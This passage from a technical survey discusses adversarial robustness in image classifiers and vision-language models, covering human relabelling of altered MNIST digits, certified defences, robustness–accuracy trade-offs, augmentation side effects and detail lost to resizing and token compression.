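At a bound of 0.4, the sign of x₁, which is the oracle's rule, gets the better standard score. At 0.99, the sign of x₂ does, but an adversary can make that rule wrong on every input by changing x₁ alone. A test set drawn from the same cleaned data would not reveal the problem, because it contains no inputs where x₁ has been altered and x₂ has not.

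Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST contains such features. The number of pixels brighter than one half is probably a poor guide to whether a digit in general is an 8, but in MNIST it helps to predict 8s, even after every pixel is changed by 0.4.

If developers know that x₂ is irrelevant, they can randomise it in training. The sign of x₂ then no longer helps prediction, and no rule can exceed 50% robust accuracy when the bound is 0.5 or more. Developers would at least see from the poor score that the bound was too large.

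The same model explains false alarms less well. As Tramèr and colleagues define the data, the label depends only on x₁, so the most accurate classifier is the sign of x₁, which no change below 0.5 can flip. They state instead that the most accurate classifier puts some weight on the d weak features, so a tiny change to all of them at once can flip its answer. They mention that x₁ could also be hard to learn. A classifier would then have a reason to use the weak features.

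### The separate conflict between robustness and accuracy

A better-known debate is about whether adversarial training must lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues described a dataset on which any highly accurate classifier is easy to fool, and suggested that accuracy and robustness may be inherently opposed. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues dispute that this applies to real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020).

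Researchers measured the distance between each training image and the nearest one from a different class, defining distance as the largest difference at any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance was 0.737 for MNIST, where they give 0.1 as a typical limit on input changes, and 0.212 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where they give 0.031. Classes in two other collections were also well separated once the researchers excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images.

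If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. Such a change leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the drop in accuracy comes from current training methods, which either don't make the network's output vary smoothly enough or produce robustness that doesn't carry over to new data.

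The proof gives every altered input the label of the original, whether or not a person would agree. For MNIST, r can be as large as 0.368, yet Tramèr and colleagues made images within 0.3 of the originals that people read as different digits. The nearest-class rule could miss those changes and still score perfectly on both ordinary accuracy and the standard measure of robust accuracy. Reconciling robustness with accuracy therefore does not resolve the conflict between false alarms and misses.

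Ordinary accuracy may still suffer in practice. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks for which a fully robust classifier always exists, but learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning a perfectly accurate one. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off to requiring a model's output to stay constant near each example. It proposes requiring equivariance instead, so that the output changes as the correct answer does. According to the paper, a shortage of training data can still produce a trade-off under this definition.

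### Whether the conflict is fundamental

Tramèr and colleagues call the trade-offs "fundamental" in their paper's title. That is fair if we fix a misaligned distance and require the model to keep its answer within a single bound, because the conflict then follows almost directly from the definitions. But a model that agreed with the oracle on every input would make neither error under any distance. Robust error would still penalise this model wherever ε exceeded ε*(x), which is a fault of the measure. A developer also can't use the argument to predict how many more misses to expect from a given reduction in false alarms.

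In their 2019 workshop paper, Jacobsen and colleagues construct several classifiers to help distinguish the possibilities. The simplest is a constant model, which gives every input the same label and so never responds to an irrelevant change. From this example, they conclude that researchers should track accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together.

Another classifier turns every pixel of a digit pure black or white, using a threshold of 0.5, before passing the image to a network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes of almost 0.5 rarely have any effect. However, the threshold also erases grey strokes that a person can see. An image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1, and no network placed after the threshold could tell them apart. The same threshold makes the classifier robust to irrelevant changes and causes it to miss changes that matter.

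Their third construction returns to the task of telling two spheres apart, this time with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier computes an input's distance from the centre using only 490 coordinates and compares it with a threshold b between the radii. It is right on nearly 100% of ordinary test points, but both errors are possible:

- To cause a false alarm, start on the outer sphere. Shrink the 490 visible coordinates until their combined length is below b, then enlarge the ten hidden ones so that the point stays on the outer sphere. The classifier now answers "inner".
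- To cause a miss, start on the inner sphere. Leave the visible coordinates alone and enlarge the hidden ones until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still answers "inner".

For a typical inner point, the combined length of the hidden coordinates must grow from about 0.14 to 0.84, a change of 0.70. If b is above 1, each attack works from only one of the two spheres, because the classifier labels every inner point correctly. A test that used only one kind of attack, or started from only one sphere, could therefore find no fault. Unlike with the black-and-white classifier, there is no trade-off here, because both errors come from the ten missing coordinates and restoring them would remove both.

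Jacobsen and colleagues make a similar point about linear maps. A matrix's largest and smallest singular values are the most and the least it can scale the size of an input change. If the largest is high, a small change can have a big effect, and if the smallest is near zero, some changes have almost no effect. The two values are independent in general. For a rotation, both equal 1, so it neither magnifies nor hides any change.

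It is therefore mathematically possible for a model to avoid both errors, but current networks are far from doing so. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose CLIP similarity to a given caption was at least 0.6, about twice the usual score for real photographs. The images they found varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and the number was as high for a caption of random letters as for a meaningful one.

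### Limits that vary and distances that follow perception

One response is to give each example its own limit. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. Its method sets larger limits where classes are farther apart.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, compare the rule that is best on ordinary inputs with the rule that is best when every answer must hold within the same radius r. For some data with cleanly separated classes, a radius only slightly too large makes these two rules disagree on half of all inputs. They propose that a model should keep its answer around each input x at least as far as the best ordinary rule does. Since nobody knows that rule in advance, they estimate the radius from the distance between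 x and the nearest training example with a different label. Using at most half that distance ensures that regions with different labels never overlap.

This estimate depends on the training data containing examples near the true boundary. On MNIST, half the smallest distance between classes is about 0.37, measured by the largest pixel change, but people's answers can change within 0.3. The method would then set limits that are too large because the data lacks examples near the boundary, which is also why the overly robust rule passes its tests. Other methods set the limit where the model starts to make mistakes, which may not be where the correct answer changes. One of these, MMA, did not improve on standard adversarial training against strong attacks, according to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024).

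Even a perfect limit for each example would not always prevent both errors. In the two-feature example, a limit of 0.2 at x would prevent the miss at (−0.1, 0) but still leave (0.2, 0.5) outside the region, so the region's shape has to change as well as its size. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) replaces balls of a fixed radius with regions that depend on the surrounding data. In theory, this leads to the most robust classifier that keeps the best possible accuracy, though the method still learns the regions from the data.

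Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, keep a single outer bound but treat the changes inside it differently. At 16 brightness levels out of 255, some altered CIFAR-10 images look unchanged, while others begin to resemble another class, such as a frog that partly looks like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training would insist on "frog" for all of them. Once the bound has grown to three quarters of its final size, their method alternates between two kinds of training step:

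1. To find irrelevant changes, it searches for an image that the model gets wrong but that stays close to the original under LPIPS, a learned distance that matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. It then trains the model to give the altered image the same prediction as the original.
2. To find changes that may alter the meaning, it searches without LPIPS. The training target is then a mixture of the model's predictions for the original and for a more heavily altered version, so the model may partly change its answer.

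The method still has no oracle, so its second step uses the model's own prediction as a substitute. LPIPS could separate the two kinds of change only when its underlying network had been adversarially trained. The researchers say that finding a perceptually aligned distance is as hard as building a network that replicates the oracle. Their method modestly improved robustness while keeping ordinary accuracy about the same. They did not measure misses directly, because labelling the altered images would have been expensive, so the results don't establish that the model's predictions change when an image's meaning does. They also observed that smaller alterations change the meaning of low-contrast images than of high-contrast ones, which is another reason to doubt that one bound can work for all images.

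### Robust models with less invariant inner features

Some evidence seems to point the other way. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the activations R(x) just before a network's final classification. They took a source image and adjusted it until its activations matched those of an unrelated target image:

minimise over δ: ‖R(source + δ) − R(target)‖

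For a standard network, the adjusted image had nearly the same activations as the target but still looked like the source. For an adversarially trained network, the adjusted image came to resemble the target, and a close match required a change far larger than the training bound. In this respect, adversarial training had made the network less prone to give different-looking images nearly the same activations. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) similarly found that the changes robust networks ignore are, on average, more interpretable than those a standard ResNet-50 ignores.

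Tramèr and colleagues reply that these results concern inner activations and changes of any size, while their own argument concerns final answers and changes within a bound. Both findings can be true of the same network. Its activations may differ clearly between a 3 and a slightly altered image that people read as a 5, yet its last layer may still label both "3". Training with too large a bound rewards the network for giving that label, even if its earlier layers distinguish the two images.

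### Matching the oracle's gradient

Avrutskiy (2023), in *Training Image Derivatives*, shows most directly how a model could escape the conflict. The argument applies to outputs that vary smoothly, such as a coordinate or a score. Let N be the network's output and O the oracle's, with gradients ∇N and ∇O, the directions in which each rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, we can construct two attacks by removing from each gradient the part that lies along the other:

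D_inv = ∇O − (∇N·∇O) ∇N / ‖∇N‖²

D_sen = ∇N − (∇N·∇O) ∇O / ‖∇O‖²

A small step along D_inv changes the correct output but not the network's, which produces a miss. A small step along D_sen changes the network's output but not the correct one, which produces a false alarm.

In the two-feature example, O = x₁ and N = x₁ − 0.5x₂, so ∇O = (1, 0) and ∇N = (1, −0.5). A step of D_inv = (0.2, 0.4) raises O by 0.2 but leaves N unchanged, because 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. The other attack, D_sen = (0, −0.5), raises N by 0.25 and leaves O unchanged. If the network learned to ignore x₂, the gradients would be equal and both attack directions would be zero.

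Conventional robust training, such as adding random noise to an image while keeping its label, trains the network not to change its output at all. Avrutskiy instead trains the network to respond to each small change as the oracle does, and the oracle's response is often close to zero but not exactly zero.

This is possible in the demonstration task because the oracle can be computed. A network receives a 41-by-41-pixel picture of a cube and must locate its corners. For any altered picture, the oracle's answer is the cube whose picture is closest to it in Euclidean distance. The cube can move and turn in only six independent ways, so Avrutskiy can calculate how the correct answer changes with any small change in the pixels. On this task, the method made the network about twice as robust and five times as accurate as the best network trained to keep its output constant.

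Each network of limited size still had some trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since a final round of training for accuracy alone made it slightly less robust. Larger networks improved on both measures. The gradient argument also covers only small steps from an image, and it needs an oracle whose response can be calculated. A program that draws cubes provides one, but there is no formula for how an oracle responds to photographs of cats and dogs.

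## Experiments on digits and photographs

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues asked people to label altered digits from MNIST, then the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand fairly large changes.

### Turning one digit into another

The researchers wanted small edits that make people read a different digit. They did not tailor the edits to any model, so they could test every model with one set of human labels. For edits that change few pixels, their program works as follows:

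1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images slightly, and find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might be a 3.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness scale and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and use a generative network to judge which result looks most like a genuine digit.

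Selecting clusters halves the size of the edit on average, because many of the differences between one person's 8 and another's 3 have nothing to do with which digit each wrote. Successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

A second program changes no pixel by more than ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, it blends the original digit towards a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

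Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters gave the image the same new label. All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so carelessness can explain little of how they labeled the altered ones.

| Limit on the edit | Automated edits that changed people's label | Hand-made edits that changed it |
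|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% | – |
| ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

(For the few-pixel edits, the paper also counts 34 images that kept their original label and 18 without a consensus. With the 55 successes that makes 107 out of 100, so at least one figure is wrong.)

At ε = 0.4, a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program at changing an image into a different digit. The program's lower rate is therefore due more to its own limits than to MNIST, where most images seem to be within 0.4 of an image of a different digit.

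### How the models answered

The next table covers only automated edits that changed the label people gave, and shows how often each model gave the new label. On unaltered digits, every model agreed with people 99% of the time.

| Model | Few pixels | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse, a defence against few-pixel changes | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
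| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, each pixel within 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance within 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks edits outside the limits that the defence was built for. For example, the network trained with a limit of 0.3 per pixel was not built to handle changes of 0.4, so Tramèr and colleagues do not count its 16% as a successful attack on the defence, though the network still gave the wrong answer. This exception does not apply to Binary-ABS. It scored 60% in the standard test at ε = 0.4, which counts the original label as correct, but it agreed with people 8% of the time when the digit had really changed.

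The models did worse at ε = 0.3 than at 0.4 because the table includes only edits that changed people's minds. Among these, the 0.3 edits change the pixels less, so a model is less likely to respond to them. There are also few examples at 0.3. The percentages in the three columns fit samples of 55, 21 and 37 images, so a single image moves the middle column by almost five points.

A model can score low even when its answer changes in response to an edit, because switching to a third digit, neither the original nor the new one, also counts as a failure. The undefended network got two thirds of the ε = 0.3 edits wrong, so defences worsen a weakness that exists without them.

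The fifth row is the strongest evidence against adversarial training. In the standard few-pixel test, the network trained with a limit of 0.3 per pixel scored 0%, the same as the undefended network. But it agreed with people on only 56% of few-pixel edits, compared with 80% for the undefended network. For this kind of change, the training made the network worse at detecting new digits without reducing its false alarms.

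### A valid proof and a wrong label

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, their model's answer stays correct under any edit that changes no pixel by more than 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 automated edits at ε = 0.4, including those that had not changed people's label. Its label matched the original for 96% of them and matched people's for 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made digits, its label matched people's 12% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

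A model that never changed its answer would do about as well. People relabelled 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so such a model would be right on the remaining 63% and 12%. The certified model departed from the original label on only 4 of the 100 automated images, so it must have missed at least 33 of the 37 changes of meaning.

The proof correctly shows that the output stays fixed within the bound. But calling this 87% accuracy is right only if the correct label also stays fixed, and for many of these images it changes.

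### Stronger training and augmentation

Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to resist changes to each pixel, with limits on the change ranging from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often about the altered digits, and even limits below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. A second series, trained to resist changes to a few pixels, showed the same pattern on digits altered in that way.

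The benefit of adversarial training stops near the limit used in training, but the harm can extend further, even when that limit is cautious. A network trained at 0.2 scored only 6% in the standard test at 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at recognising digits whose meaning had changed within 0.3.

Augmentation helped somewhat. The training algorithm first rotated and shifted each digit slightly, then searched for the worst change within ε. Rotating and shifting the digits weakens misleading clues that depend on MNIST's digits being centred and upright. The augmented networks' labels matched people's more often. The networks also became harder to train as ε grew, a sign that the limit was becoming too large. From 0.25 upwards, the researchers had to start with a smaller limit and raise it in steps. But even with augmentation, networks trained with large limits did worse on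 the altered digits than the undefended network.

### Training against both errors

One way to help a model that misses altered digits is to include some in its training. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022) tried this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* by adding two penalties to adversarial training. Each penalty compares an original digit with an altered version of it and with a digit from another class, and pushes the network to represent the original more like the altered version than like the other digit. Both measure similarity by the angle between the network's internal representations. One penalty uses ordinary adversarial noise, and the other uses edits made with the method of Tramèr and colleagues.

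| Training | Accuracy on adversarial noise | Accuracy on edits meant to change the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With the noise penalty | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With both penalties | 98.98% | 87.80% |

The noise penalty alone gained 0.2 points on noise and lost about three on the other edits. With both penalties, the network gained about two points on those edits and lost nothing on noise.

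It is unclear whether this result is encouraging, because the two-page paper does not state which label counts as correct for the edited digits in the last column, and it reports no human labelling. If the original label counts, a higher score could mean that the model missed more changes in meaning. The formula also pulls the edited digit towards the original, which is the wrong direction if the edit has changed its meaning. The noise came from a one-step attack, which is much weaker than the repeated searches in other studies.

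Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) were more careful about labels in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 altered digits with the earlier program and had ten people label them. They tested on 100 hand-made digits that Tramèr and colleagues had published.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Adversarial noise, ε = 0.3 | Hand-made edits |
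|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The network lost much of its resistance to noise when it was trained on altered digits after adversarial training. Training on both at once gave a better balance. The choice of labels mattered more than the order of training. When the researchers replaced the human labels in the third row with the algorithm's, the last two scores fell to 17.4% and 28.0%.

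Compared with adversarial training, training on both at once scored 13 points higher on the hand-made edits and 10 points lower on noise. If we treat the score on edits as a hit rate and the errors on noise as false alarms, d′ is about 1.4 for both networks. By this rough measure, joint training lowered the network's threshold for changing its answer but did not improve its ability to tell the two kinds of change apart.

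The scores fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds the network reached 87% on noise and 76% on edits, for a d′ of about 1.8. But Rauter and colleagues picked that round after seeing the results, and with 100 test images of each kind, the improvement could be due to chance. They had only 500 altered digits to train on, so a larger set might improve the scores.

### From digits to photographs

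Such edits are unusually easy to find in MNIST, since a few strokes separate a 3 from an 8. Tramèr and colleagues argue that photographs have the same problem wherever the object is small. An ImageNet photo of a goldfinch became a pineapple through a change with a Euclidean size of 19, much as the tennis ball photo became a strawberry. They also cite an altered cat photo that looked like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class, although no pixel had changed by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. On the small photos of CIFAR-10, some defences aimed to resist changes of 32 levels, though other researchers had found that changes of 25 levels could reliably fool human labellers.

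In 2020 these were only illustrations, because nobody could train a network robust enough on photographs for the increase in misses to show up. Adversarial training has improved since then, and attacks on the more robust networks have begun to produce images that people also label differently from the originals.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photos to change a network's answer, then showed them to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. With a Euclidean limit of 30, changes designed against a standard network had almost no effect on people. With changes designed against an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which participants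 then reported 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time was not the main reason for these effects.

A distance of 30 means a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per colour value. It is ten times the limit used to train the network, so the experiment doesn't show that changes within ordinary training limits can alter an image's meaning.

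Better evidence on that point comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% accuracy, a record at the time, under a standard set of attacks with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. Three team members and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

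By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, or about 280 images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest were mostly too unclear to label. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. Assuming people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%.

To score 100% on this benchmark, a network would have to keep answering "horse" when most people see a dog. The researchers found at least one such image among those produced by the milder attacks used in training, so adversarial training can teach this mistake directly.

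The study used only three human raters, all from the research team. More importantly, they did not relabel the 7,371 attacked images on which the network had kept the correct original answer. Some of these may also have changed their meaning, and those would count as misses. The study therefore shows that the benchmark overstates false alarms on CIFAR-10, but leaves the miss rate unknown.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect on CIFAR-100, also with a limit of 8 levels. A lecture audience mostly classified an attacked house as a road and an attacked sea as a mountain, as the model did. This is an anecdote about two images, and the audience had only a few classes to choose from.

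Current networks are still much less robust on photographs than on digits. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet networks that classify 71–80% of ordinary photos correctly, but only 42–62% when attacks may change each pixel by up to 4 levels. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 26–64% for a wider group of robust networks under the same limit.

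In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) distorted CIFAR-10 photos far beyond the usual limits while keeping a network's answer and its near-total confidence unchanged. Adversarial training did not help. A second network recognised only about half of the distorted photos, and a pilot study with five people also suggested that the photos were hard to recognise. Most of the photos turn into coloured noise, so, like the noise metamers, they do not count as misses.

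Reznik and colleagues avoided that problem by using an image generator, which produced object-like pictures that people classified fairly consistently. They searched for pictures that two robust networks confidently labeled differently, made 1,008 of them, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched one network and not the other. But no network did noticeably better than the others, although one with human-like categories could have matched people's choices in most of its comparisons.

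A fairer comparison tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks that scored higher under attack were no closer to human judgement than the rest.

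## Details lost through augmentation, resizing and compression

In the digit experiments, every network received the same strokes that people saw, so any change a network missed was present in its input. But many image systems discard part of a picture before the model can use it. For example, an app may shrink a photo to a quarter of its width, and the model's first stages may then merge or drop parts of what remains. Both kinds of miss look the same in the model's output, but they need different fixes. More training may teach a network to respond to a detail it has learned to ignore, but training the later steps will not restore a detail that an earlier step removed.

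The data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let y be the correct answer, x the original image and g any step that works from x alone. Then

I(y; g(x)) ≤ I(y; x)

where I is mutual information, as before. Processing can preserve what an image reveals about the answer or reduce it, but cannot increase it, and the same holds for every later step. A model can still guess a lost letter from its knowledge of language. That knowledge comes from training rather than from the picture, so the guess tends to fail on unusual words and is little help with digits.

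Researchers can test whether a detail has survived to some stage of a network by training a new classifier on that stage's output. As with the nuisance classifier, success shows that the detail is still there, but the classifier may fail even when the detail is present.

### When an altered copy needs a different label

Augmentation keeps the original label on every altered copy, which was harmless for slightly rotated or shifted MNIST digits. Mirroring a photo of a cat is also harmless, but mirroring turns a "b" into a "d" and a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow. Random colour changes help a network recognise a car in different lighting, but they also train it to confuse red and green warning lights, or two bird species that differ mainly in plumage. A random crop can remove a small object entirely, so the network has only the background to link to the label.

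*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proved that false labels created by augmentation cause errors that better training cannot remove. Let T(x) be an altered copy of x that keeps the original label y in training. If the oracle o gives the copy a different label, then o(T(x)) ≠ y. A model f that fits its training data perfectly has f(T(x)) = y, so it must disagree with the oracle on that copy, and a larger network would only fit the false label more closely.

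The problem is harder to avoid in self-supervised learning, where developers choose the augmentations before they know what the network will be used for. In a common method, contrastive learning, the network receives two altered copies of one photo and many other photos. Its loss is

−log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ]

Here q and k⁺ are the network's representations of the two copies, each k⁻ is its representation of another photo, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the two copies' representations become more alike. If the copies differ in rotation, the network can lower the loss by leaving rotation out of the representation.

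Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the effect on photos from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained networks with MoCo, a contrastive method, then froze them and trained linear classifiers on their features. One classifier predicted the object's class, and the other predicted which of four orientations the photo was in.

| Training | Which way up | Object |
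|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with random rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo with both copies rotated alike | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| LooC with random rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Random rotation lowered the first classifier's score by 18 points, to 43.3%, and didn't improve the results on objects. That score is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the features retained some information about rotation. A more complex classifier might have found more.

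The last row is the researchers' own method, leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), which adds several small output branches to one shared network. One branch is trained to ignore every augmentation. Another is trained to match copies of a photo that have the same rotation and distinguish them from copies of that photo at other angles, while ignoring changes in colour. A third is trained to distinguish changes in colour while ignoring rotation. All the branches can succeed only if the shared network keeps information about both rotation and colour.

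On a set of 1,010 plant and animal species, accuracy rose from 36.2% with ordinary MoCo to 46.1% with a version of LooC that combines the features of all the branches. Separating the features accounted for less than half of that gain. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo the same three augmentations (colour, rotation and texture) and a similarly enlarged feature set, it reached 43.4%, against 45.9% for LooC.

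Keeping a detail also creates a problem, because the next classifier may rely on it when it is misleading. Features insensitive to all three augmentations scored 38.5% on species and 48.0% on photos damaged by noise, blur or weather. Adding the texture features raised the species score to 43.0% but lowered the score on damaged photos to 44.1%. The classifier had learned from clean photos, where texture is a good clue, so it still relied on texture when noise had spoiled it.

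Later methods try to keep both kinds of information with fewer drawbacks. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the usual invariance training at the network's final output and adds an equivariance objective at an intermediate layer, so that the layer's values change predictably when the image is transformed. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) argues that separate branches learn redundant features because they treat the two objectives as independent, so it lets the branches share what they have in common.

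Ordinary augmentation doesn't always erase information about the transformation, either. *SEIS* (2026) measured invariance and equivariance in a classification network trained with and without geometric augmentation. With augmentation, the invariance score in the deepest layer rose from about 0.28 to 0.41, and an equivariance score rose from about 0.45 to 0.62. A network can therefore become more tolerant of a transformation while preserving more of the geometry. Contrastive training pushes the network more directly to discard the difference, which may be why Xiao and colleagues found that information was lost.

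### Which classes cropping harms

Balestriero and colleagues also measured how augmentation affects individual classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops and varied the smallest share of the photo that a crop could contain, from 100% down to 8%. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "academic gown" from 62% to 40% and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. When the researchers reused the networks on iNaturalist, a collection of 10,000 classes of living things, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%, even though only the original ImageNet training had used the crops.

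Part of the explanation is that a crop preserves the label for some classes and not for others. Six ready-made networks still recognised some classes from 8% of a photo, while for others accuracy began to fall once about half the photo was gone. But weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that doesn't alter the images, also harmred particular classes. The results also varied by architecture. At the 99% confidence level, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped a given class for 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50, 0.7% with a small vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

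Balestriero and colleagues then tried to fix this by not cropping the classes that suffered, but accuracy on those classes still fell. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car". The network learns to label wheels as cars, so accuracy on the "wheel" class drops even if nobody crops the wheel photos. To prevent this, developers need to crop the car photos less severely.

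Kirichenko and colleagues also found that much of the reported harm came from ImageNet's labels. Each photo has one official label, although it may show several objects or fit two classes equally well. When every reasonable label was counted as correct, the average drop in accuracy for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on the barn spider, Balestriero and colleagues' main example, no longer dropped at all and was highest with the strongest cropping. The earlier *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reported that cropping lowered accuracy on the class "maillot" by 21 points. That loss was probably an artefact of the labels too, because ImageNet also has a class called "maillot, tank suit", and Kirichenko and colleagues list the two as practically indistinguishable.

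Even with the better labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points. About half of the confusions among the most affected classes were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and about a tenth were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow. The next table compares four cropping policies, using the official labels.

| Cropping policy | 50 harmed classes | All 1,000 classes |
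|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 53.9% | 76.8% |
| Mild for every class | 59.1% | 74.7% |
| None for the harmed classes | 43.0% | 76.1% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 56.3% | 76.7% |

The last policy recovers nearly half of the accuracy that the harmed classes lost to strong cropping, and lowers average accuracy by only 0.1 points. It requires first training networks at several cropping strengths to find which classes they wrongly predict.

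More recent work, such as *IPF-RDA* (2025), instead tries to preserve the information that identifies an image's class while augmentation varies the rest. The paper cautions against using saliency maps to find that information. These maps highlight the pixels that seem to influence a network most, which may not be the ones that distinguish the class.

### From photograph to tokens

Resizing can remove details from a picture before a network receives it, whereas augmentation affects what the network learns from the picture. Suppose an app reduces a photo from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750. Letters on a notice in the photo that were 24 pixels high are now 6 pixels high. If the app shrinks the photo by averaging, each new pixel replaces a square of 16 old ones, and any arrangement of dark and light with the same average gives the same result. The bar that distinguishes an "e" from a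 "c" might have been 3 pixels thick, but it is now thinner than one pixel and shows up as a grey smudge at best. People can read fonts designed to be 6 or 7 pixels high, but shrinking a photo does not redraw its letters to fit the new grid.

The model then cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers for the language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, uses a CLIP encoder that takes images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 tokens, as *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) describes. In an image 336 pixels wide, the letters on the notice would be 2 pixels high.

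Newer models accept larger images and merge neighbouring patches to limit the number of tokens. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) gives the formula for Qwen3-VL:

number of tokens = height × width / (16 × 16 × 4)

The patches are 16 pixels wide, and the model merges them four to one, so each token covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. The photo would need about 11,700 tokens at full size and about 730 after the reduction. One token covers roughly one letter in the original and a square more than five letters high in the small version.

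Merging tokens does not necessarily remove a detail, because a token contains many numbers and can describe a lot of what is in its square. Training determines how much the token keeps. Dropping tokens is more drastic, because the language model loses any information in them that a neighbouring token doesn't also carry. Some methods cut InternVL's 256 tokens for a tile of 448 by 448 pixels to as few as 32.

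A model can still do well on a general test when its input images are compressed. Qwen2-VL already merges image tokens four to one, and *VisCo* (2026) compresses them further, in one demonstration producing a caption from a single token. But a caption mainly requires the main subject of the picture, so this demonstration doesn't show that compression preserves small details, such as the one digit that a question about an invoice may depend on.

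### Tests of small and dense text

The resolution at which reading fails depends on letter size, and reading fails abruptly when letters are below a certain size. This reconciles two studies that seem to disagree about resolution.

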